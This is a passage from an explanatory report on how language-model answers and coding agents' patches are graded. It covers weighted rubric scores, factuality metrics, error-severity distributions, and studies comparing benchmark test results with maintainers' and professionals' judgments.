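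After the answer is split into claims, the VITAL metrics add a step in which a model labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, whether or not the claim is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that a trusted source supports. For VITAL recall, a model extracts a list of facts from source documents, and the score is the share of the vital facts on that list that the answer includes. In effect, vital items have a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Two yes-or-no flags also show whether any vital claim is unsupported and whether any vital fact is missing.

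To test these metrics, Wanner and colleagues took 6,733 questions from six existing datasets and had GPT-4o write a paragraph answering each. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of each paragraph, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified. The table gives results for the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer, such as a name or a number.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
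|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary recall | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Flagged: unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Flagged: missing vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Most of the difference arises because fewer claims count as vital. The original answers contained 22.4 claims on average, of which 4.3 were vital, so one wrong claim lowers ordinary precision by about 4 points and VITAL precision by about 23. Open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, produced 11.3 vital claims per answer, and VITAL precision fell by only 7 points, compared with 5 for ordinary precision.

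The first flag caught almost 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some originals may have been wrong, since GPT-4o wrote them and nobody corrected them. Others may have made true claims that the source documents didn't cover. If all the originals were right, the flag's balanced accuracy would be only 0.72.

GPT-4o wrote the answers, falsified them, labeled the claims and checked them, so the falsified facts may match the claims labeled vital only because the same model chose both. The test set shows that the metrics react strongly to important mistakes, but because it contains no planted trivial errors, it doesn't show how often they would also react strongly to a trivial claim mislabeled as vital.

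### Weights from comparing criteria

*Not All Criteria Matter* tests a way of deriving weights from simple comparisons. GPT-4.1 reads the task and two criteria and decides which should count for more. It does this in both orders, and its choice stands only if the two verdicts agree. Each choice then becomes a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1. Here is an invented example with three criteria for an answer about paracetamol:

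| | Dose | Liver warning | Year of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dose** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Liver warning** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Year of sale** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Here they are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for example by also ranking the year above the dose, GPT-4.1 reviews them once. The software keeps the revised comparisons only if they are more consistent.

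The comparisons rank the criteria but don't measure how much more important one is than another. If the dose criterion were judged more important than nine trivial criteria that all tied with each other, its weight would be the weight of each trivial criterion multiplied by the chosen ratio, so the ratio would determine which of the two earlier paracetamol answers scored higher. The weights can reflect the difference between a fatal error and an annoying one only if someone chooses the ratio with that difference in mind.

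The experiment used the same criteria and marks throughout. The next table shows how often the higher-scoring answer was the one labeled better in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model assigns weights | Overlap discounted | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
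| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Pairwise comparisons gained 2.6 points on average over equal weights, while asking a model for all the weights at once gained 0.2. The researchers chose the ratio separately for each benchmark and don't mention using held-out data to choose it, which may overstate their method's gain. Any overstatement is probably small, because accuracy hardly changed among the ratios they tested from 2 upwards.

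The method in the "overlap discounted" column gives less weight to criteria that tend to receive the same marks and ignores importance, yet it achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain. Much of the trouble with equal weights therefore seems to be double counting. In one example from the paper, an answer about opening hours wins because the same recommendation earns marks under three overlapping criteria.

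Changing the grader affected accuracy far more than changing the weights did. On JudgeBench, with equal weights, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised accuracy from 58.9% to 80.2%.

The weights also affected training. A small Qwen model trained on the comparison-weighted score reached a length-adjusted win rate of 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.1% for the same model trained with equal weights. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final answers, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

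### Missing information and wrong information

Weights can apply to contradictions as well as coverage. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the WIMPE framework, in which GPT-4o splits a reference answer into scoring points, each with a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). The alignment score is the weighted average of how well the graded answer covers each point, with half credit for partial coverage. A separate conflict score is the weighted share of points that the graded answer contradicts.

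Yu and colleagues compared these scores mainly with GPT-4o's rankings of answers from ten models, keeping only answers that were far apart in the ranking. The alignment score's correlation with the rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.88 across ten tasks and was usually higher than that of a checklist or a general scale. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, so biases common to its rankings and scores could have raised the correlation.

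The weights made almost no difference. When Yu and colleagues tried equal weights on three tasks, the correlation went from 0.545 to 0.540, from 0.582 to 0.592 and from 0.338 to 0.333. Even random weights lowered it by less than 0.04. WIMPE's advantage seems to come from having specific points to check.

The alignment score also tends to treat missing information as worse than wrong information. Points with no credit were mostly ones that the answer left out or replaced with something irrelevant, while vague and wrong statements were common among points with half credit. Suppose a reference answer about paracetamol has three points: the maximum dose (weight 3), the time between doses (2) and what the drug treats (1). Two answers get the last two points right:

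| | Alignment | Conflict | Alignment − conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no maximum dose | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gives 12 grams, for half credit | 4.5/6 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.25 |

Half credit for a wrong figure is defensible in a score for topic coverage, because the answer at least includes a maximum dose, which the reader needs. But a quality score should rank a wrong dose below a missing one, because a wrong dose is more dangerous.

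Yu and colleagues suggest that scorers can use the conflict score to treat wrong information as serious, and subtracting it restores the right order in this example. However, their merged score combines alignment with a general quality scale and leaves out the conflict score. Anyone who uses WIMPE to score advice that people might act on should report conflicts separately or give no credit for a contradicted point.

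### More elaborate weighting with no gain

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, also kept the criteria and marks fixed, but found no consistent benefit from changing how the marks were combined. They compared a flat list with a tree like PaperBench's, each with and without a discount for overlapping criteria. The figures show how often the combined score picked the preferred answer.

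| How the marks combine | DeepSeek V4 Flash's marks | Llama 3.1 405B's marks |
|---|---|---|
| List | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| List, overlap discounted | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree, overlap discounted | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The score for the plain list already used importance weights, which a model had assigned by rating every criterion from 1 to 5. The result is good evidence that a tree or an overlap discount adds little to simple importance weights. It doesn't show that importance weights are useless, because the comparison wasn't with equal weights.

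A hierarchy helped more when graders used it to understand the criteria than when they used it to skip some of them. Qian and colleagues edited correct answers so that each violated chosen criteria, then checked whether a grader marked exactly those criteria as unmet. With one violation per answer, DeepSeek marked every criterion correctly 26.8% of the time when it saw each criterion alone and 30.8% when it also saw the headings above it. Llama improved from 33.9% to 37.3%. Letting a grader skip the criteria under headings that looked fine didn't help, because a grader that wrongly passed a heading missed every violation under it.

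Even with the headings, both graders made at least one mistake on more than 60% of these answers. Better weights can't correct a wrong mark, and a large weight increases its effect on the score. If the dose has a weight of 5 and nine other criteria each have a weight of 1, one wrong mark on the dose moves the score by 36 points, compared with 10 if all the weights were equal.

Important criteria aren't necessarily easier to mark, either. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports, their agreement (kappa) was 0.48 on "nice-to-have" criteria, 0.57 on supporting ones and 0.53 on core ones. On core criteria for the top-ranked system's reports, it was only 0.31.

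### Giving less weight to uncertain marks

Unreliable marks can be given less weight. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask a grader the same question about each criterion in six different wordings. The majority verdict becomes the mark, and disagreement among the six verdicts lowers its weight.

The size of the reduction comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with past cases whose answers are known. Here the past cases are about 2,000 labeled marks. For each one, the software measures how far the share of prompts that passed the criterion was from the correct verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If all six prompts wrongly passed a criterion, the distance is 1. If one of the six was wrong, it is 1/6. The weight of a new mark is

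weight = (1 + past marks at least as far off) / (1 + all past marks)

where the new mark's distance assumes that its majority verdict is right. Suppose there are 1,999 past marks. A unanimous new mark has a distance of 0, so every past mark is at least as far off and the weight is 2,000/2,000 = 1. If one prompt disagrees and 299 past marks were off by 1/6 or more, the weight is 300/2,000 = 0.15.

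Pan and colleagues prove that a correct mark will rarely get a very low weight, provided the past marks resemble the new ones. They point out that there is no matching guarantee for wrong marks. If all six prompts lead to the same mistake, that mistake gets full weight.

The method beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of grader and benchmark, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. Average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 76.7%. Using the majority verdict with equal weights reached 73.1%, so repeated marking explains only about a quarter of the gain. Some individual results rest on few cases. ResearchQA, for example, has 169 pairs, so a gain of 6.5 points there is about 11 pairs.

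This kind of weighting can be dangerous when the hardest criterion to judge is also the most serious. Take the paracetamol answer with nine true claims and a deadly dose. If the grader passes the nine claims unanimously but fails the dose by five prompts to one, the score is

9 / (9 + 0.15) = 98%

compared with 90% under equal weights. The single mistaken prompt almost erases the fatal error. For ranking ordinary answers, the discount is useful. On a blocker, disagreement should send the answer to a person.

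### Equal error rates, different errors

Weights based on severity would matter little if all models made the same mix of trivial and serious errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether they do, using 10,000 factual questions and 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two other models scored the error in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (a confident invention) in half-point steps. Human raters also scored a sample, and the average of three raters' scores was reliable.

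Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of m or higher. If b is 1, errors of severity 3 or higher are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or higher. If b is 0.6, they are a quarter as common. A low b therefore means a heavy tail, in which the number of errors falls slowly as severity rises.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each answered 58.6% of the questions incorrectly, but their slopes based on human ratings were 0.66 and 1.12. Of 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within 5 points of each other but clearly different slopes. The error rates are high partly because many questions were meant to provoke invented answers.

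The slope is sensitive to how the analysis is done, though. The software fits the slope only to errors above a severity cut-off, which it sets separately for each model. In the model-graded results, that cut-off was 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so their slopes describe different ranges of severity. Among models of the conventional "dense" design, larger ones had heavier tails when the software set the cut-offs but lighter tails when the cut-off was fixed at 1.5. Merging the nine severity levels into five preserved almost none of the ranking of models by slope.

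Counting severe errors shows the differences between models more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B had similar error rates (57.5% and 56.4%) and similar slopes, but Llama made 301 errors rated 3 or higher and Mistral made 41. Fifty-eight pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in how often they made such errors.

Minor errors predicted severe ones poorly. Wang used errors on the easier questions to predict the number of severe errors on the harder ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models, and too low for the other 17. This may be partly because minor and severe errors differ in kind. In the human-rated sample, 71% of the mildest errors were misremembered facts, while 39% of the most severe ones were fabrications.

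A heavy tail of rare, severe errors makes an average score hard to interpret. Suppose two models each have a 90% pass rate, but one of them gives a deadly instruction once in 1,000 answers. Giving that error a large weight has no effect if it isn't in the sample, and a test with 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing no deadly instruction.

It also makes the average unstable. If the deadly instruction appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers and carries a penalty of 1,000 points, it reduces the true average by 1 point. In a test of 1,000 answers, the measured reduction would be 0 about 37% of the time and 2 points or more about 26% of the time. Estimating the rate of such errors takes a much larger sample or questions chosen to provoke them.

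### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because *Not All Criteria Matter* compares its weights with equal ones, while Qian and colleagues started from importance ratings. Both results could hold if simple weights capture most of the available benefit. However, asking a model for weights directly gained only 0.2 points, which suggests that the ratings have to be good.

The quality of the criteria limits what weights can do, because no set of weights can reveal a difference between two answers that no criterion mentions. On RubricBench, Pan and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 Max's marks identified the preferred answer 79.1% of the time with human-checked criteria and equal weights, but only 53.8% with model-written criteria. Conformal weighting raised the second figure to just 55.1%. On ResearchQA, the gap between the two sources of criteria was much smaller, at 2.6 points.

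Changing the weights also can't reverse the order of two answers unless each meets a criterion that the other misses. Such pairs may be uncommon, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once.

Changing the weights has even less effect when the marks are correlated. Suppose the marks on ten criteria have equal variance and the dose has five times the weight of each of the others. If the marks are uncorrelated, the weighted and unweighted scores have a correlation of 0.76. If every pair of marks has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two scores rises to 0.97, and they rank most answers similarly.

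Overlap between a few criteria has the opposite effect, because equal weights then count one topic several times. This may explain why the overlap discount helped less on RubricBench, where experts wrote each criterion to test one thing, than on ResearchQA and the two benchmarks with the largest gains from model-written criteria. Qian and colleagues drew their material from RubricBench and HealthBench, which also has expert-written criteria, so they probably had less double counting to remove.

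The studies differ most in what they measure. VITAL measures how an error in the main point affects the score, while most of the others measure how often a score predicts a preference. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 pairs, the otherwise better answer contains a dangerous instruction. Getting all ten right adds at most 1 percentage point to a weighting scheme's accuracy, so a scheme that misses all ten but correctly predicts people's taste in style on 20 more pairs gains 2 points and scores higher.

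The size of any gain in preference accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether heavy weights help a score catch dangerous errors. A direct test would plant one grave error in some correct answers and several trivial errors in others, then count how often the answer with the grave error scores lower. Doulcet and colleagues planted errors of different severity in converted pages, but none of these weighting studies ran such a test on long answers.

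## Grades compared with professionals' decisions

A software project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so comparing their decisions with test results shows how much of the code that passes a benchmark's tests they would accept. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

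METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. The models ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference solutions, all of which the projects had merged years before.

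The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project restored to its state before the fix. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests. This favored the models, since nobody had asked them to write any.

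METR counted a patch as merged only if it passed the benchmark's tests and a maintainer accepted it. It counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, and maintainers saw only a small extra sample of those patches.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. They rated the average one as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of their objections must have been about minor problems. A model that wrote equally good patches would also get about 68%, which would seem poor next to a test score of 100%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches merged gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR left the test scores unadjusted because the human-written patches all pass the tests.

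| Average of the five models | Pass the tests | Merged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| After the adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The two gaps METR published imply that maintainers would reject about 42% of test-passing patches after the adjustment, which METR rounds to "roughly half", and about 61% without it.

The adjustment is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. It treats 0.68 as the maintainers' true positive rate and assumes that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of test-passing patches that deserved merging would be

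(0.395 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.51

instead of 0.395 / 0.68 = 0.58. The baseline is also uncertain. With only 47 patches, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and across that range the adjusted gap runs from about 16 to 30 points. The gap is real, but its exact size depends heavily on a few dozen human patches.

The unadjusted gap between test results and maintainers' decisions fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points when METR counted as accepted every test-passing patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being ready. Roughly a third of the original gap therefore came from patches that the maintainers considered nearly finished.

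### What the maintainers objected to

For each rejection, the maintainer chose a main reason: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two mean that the tests accepted wrong code. The third covers verbose code and ignored project conventions, which the tests were never meant to check.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches merged than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also had more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of test-passing patches, 61 and 63, GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

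The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Because pytest had only one reviewer, its larger gap may come from weaker tests, a stricter maintainer, or both.

METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompts or feedback would fix many of the problems. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) supports this caution with evidence from real projects, where agents' pull requests succeeded when the agents took part in rounds of review that moved the code towards what reviewers wanted.

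The study also covers only one benchmark and one agent program, and many stronger models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more generous, the 68% is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. METR checked whether reviewing several patches for the same issue made the maintainers harsher or more lenient over time, and found no such effect.

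### Is the gap growing?

Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR calls this only suggestive, because the result changes with the data:

| Data used | Growth of merge rate compared with test score, per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 points slower | 5.5 |
| All five, without the adjustment | 15.5 points slower | 4.6 |
| Only models that led at their release | 4.1 points slower | 12.1 |
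| scikit-learn only | 12.1 points faster | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 points slower | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 points slower | 10.5 |

Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that newer models' test-passing patches are worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of the patches that pass the tests. If the test score rises from 30% to 65%, the merge rate rises from 17% to 38%. The gap between the two rates grows from 13 to 27 points, even though the passing patches are just as good as before.

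The blog Entropic Thoughts went further and argued from the same merge rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its evidence was that a flat line predicted the rates with less error (0.0100) than a gentle upward slope (0.0129). That difference is too small, and based on too few models, to support such a broad conclusion.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. This sevenfold difference looks larger than the 24-point one, but both come from the same verdicts. SWE-bench Verified's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the calculation relies on extrapolation, and METR draws no firm conclusion from it about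 the rate of progress.

### One issue in 27, or most of the sample?

METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, to check the assumption that maintainers would reject any such patch. Valid work had failed the tests on only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

OpenAI and METR chose their samples differently. OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, where unfair tests are more likely. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, and didn't select them to be representative or difficult.

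The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests might reject a valid solution, while the maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular patch. A test that requires a certain function name is unfair even if every patch it has rejected was wrong for another reason. And a maintainer might turn down a valid solution because its code is clumsy.

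A rough calculation shows that the findings are compatible. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Suppose the same share of the 27 issues had flawed tests, half of those issues had a failed patch that was in fact sound, and the maintainers accepted 68% of sound patches. They would then approve a patch on

27 × 0.164 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 1.5 issues

which is close to the one that METR found. If 59.4% of the 27 issues had flawed tests, the expected number would be about five.

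One issue in 27 is therefore weak evidence that the tests are fair. Even for a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also relied on the 2024 screening of SWE-bench Verified, which had let through all the tasks that OpenAI later judged flawed. But the main result doesn't depend much on whether the tests are fair. About 42% of the models' patches failed the tests, so if a tenth of those were good enough to merge, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 4 points.

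### FrontierCode turns maintainers' standards into checks

Having maintainers review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe an alternative in which maintainers write down in advance what they would require of a patch. Their company, Cognition, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

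A task can use six kinds of check:

| What it examines | How it works | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Runs hidden tests | All the tests pass |
| Existing features, build and formatting | Runs a command | The exit code is zero |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code | They fail |
| Behavior, when many designs are possible | A model adapts the tests or the program so that they fit together, then the tests run | The adapted tests pass |
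| Scope | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits, sometimes with a model's help | The change stays within them |
| Code quality | A model grader reads the patch with a written criterion | Its score reaches a threshold |

The maintainer labels each criterion a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, such as wrong behavior or changes to unrelated files, while non-blockers cover qualities such as readability. If a patch passes every blocker, its score is the weighted share of all criteria, of both kinds, that it meets.

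Running the agent's tests on the old code shows whether they detect the original bug. For the faulty median function from earlier, a test with the list 3, 1, 2 fails on the old code. A test with the list 1, 2, 3 passes there, so it can't show that the bug is gone. A test that always fails would also fail on the old code, so the tests need to run on the new code too to catch this.

Adapting the tests to the submitted code can fix tests that are too narrow. In the Pylint task that OpenAI criticized, a model could change the test file's import to match the agent's name for its helper function, so that the test could check the diagram itself. However, the verdict would then depend partly on the model's judgment, and the model might weaken a test while adapting it.

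To find such weaknesses, each task's author tries to pass the checks with a deliberately bad solution and writes a correct one that differs from the reference. If the bad solution passes or the correct one fails, the checks need revising. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores distinguish them. Lead reviewers and Cognition's researchers check the results.

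### A zero for identical behavior

One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how far these checks go beyond ordinary tests. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, a program's usual channel for warnings. It must then use the function for every warning in the code. Some warnings take up several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function. A simplified version looks like this:

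```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` both write to standard error. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will split the message between the file and the screen. The criterion is a blocker, so Opus 4.8 gets zero.

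The maintainer's objection is sound, and the instructions did ask for the new function in every warning, but a zero is still harsh for something that takes a minute to repair. In a real review, the maintainer would probably ask for the change instead of discarding the work. FrontierCode has the same limitation as METR's study, because it counts a patch that needs one more review comment as a failure.

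Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the rubric's criteria, but they don't report how often maintainers agree with the rubric when they judge new patches without seeing the scores. Measuring that agreement would be the most useful test of the benchmark.

Cognition gives an accuracy figure for FrontierCode but describes it in two ways. In one place it claims an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. In another it claims 81% fewer misclassifications, which include false rejections, than "other leading benchmarks". Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro put false acceptances at 8.5% of runs and all errors at about 32.5%. An 81% reduction would bring the first rate down to 1.6% and the second to 6.2%. Until Cognition clarifies which it measured, the 81% figure is best left out of any comparison.

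### Current scores, and who publishes them

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Many of its new criteria test thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in a similar place the instructions don't mention. The newest scores below come from a comparison that Anthropic published in November, as reported in Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

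| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the patches cleared every blocker, because a patch that clears them all can still lose points on other criteria. If 60% cleared them all, those patches earned 82% of the available points on average. Cognition publishes the share that cleared every blocker separately, as the pass rate, and it is a better measure of how much of the code a maintainer would accept.

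The scores also depend on how long the models are allowed to work. Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium one. Franzen reports that Fable's highest setting raised the average cost to $44.70 a task and lowered the score.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the coding agent Devin and develops SWE-2, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that model with its FrontierCode score. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which stops models from training on them but prevents outsiders from auditing them as they did SWE-bench. The results in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* come from Cognition's own leaderboard, so they aren't an independent replication.

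There is some evidence against favoritism. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions. Cognition's engineers also don't rely on benchmark scores when they choose a model. "We trust no eval," says Silas Alberti, who worked on FrontierCode. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the engineers use each new model for a day of real work and ask whether they would keep the code.

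### Reports, spreadsheets and slides

For other kinds of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models' output with that of professionals. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed each one, taking about seven hours per task on average.

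For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. That is a little short of equality, since two equally good competitors would each win or tie more than 50% of the time if there were any ties.

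The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many dashes. Appearance also influenced the results. Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was strong on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its files more carefully, including how they looked, raised its win rate by 5 points. Experts chose the work they would rather receive, and good design is part of that, but a win rate alone doesn't show whether the better-looking report had the right numbers.

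Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for two human experts. They score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For verdicts H and A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Opposite choices count as 0, and a tie against a win counts as half. This scoring makes the agreement look better than it is. Two graders who chose at random, without looking at the work, would reach about 50% agreement if each picked the model 45% of the time, the professional 45% and a tie 10%. Above that baseline, the automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that experts reached with each other, and the experts often disagreed.

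The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it favored the style of its own model family. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. A grader validated on weak models may therefore do worse on the next generation. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access or programming languages other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute for them.

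A newer test of office work, AA-Briefcase, shows that preferences and written criteria can rank models differently. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons, by 1,800 points to 1,785, although Fable met the written requirements more often. If those points use the common Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of comparisons.

### When professionals approve faulty work

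A professional's decision is good evidence that someone would use a piece of work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work is correct. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Not every difference is a correction, but Cognition reports that its reviews often found cases that the merged code didn't handle. In one project, an AI agent found a security vulnerability that the maintainers had missed. Reviewers read code more often than they try to break it, so tests and automated searches can catch faults that an experienced maintainer misses.

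A professional's decision also depends on the setting. A maintainer may refuse a correct patch because it would be awkward to support for ten years, which doesn't matter to someone who needs a script for one afternoon. Evaluators who use maintainers' verdicts should therefore report rejections for wrong behavior separately from rejections for poor style.

Comparing two pieces of work shows which one an expert prefers, but both could contain the same dangerous mistake. A lawyer who picks the better of two contracts may still think neither is safe to sign. When a single error can do serious harm, evaluators also need to ask whether the expert would use the preferred work at all, and to follow some of the accepted work long enough for mistakes to appear.
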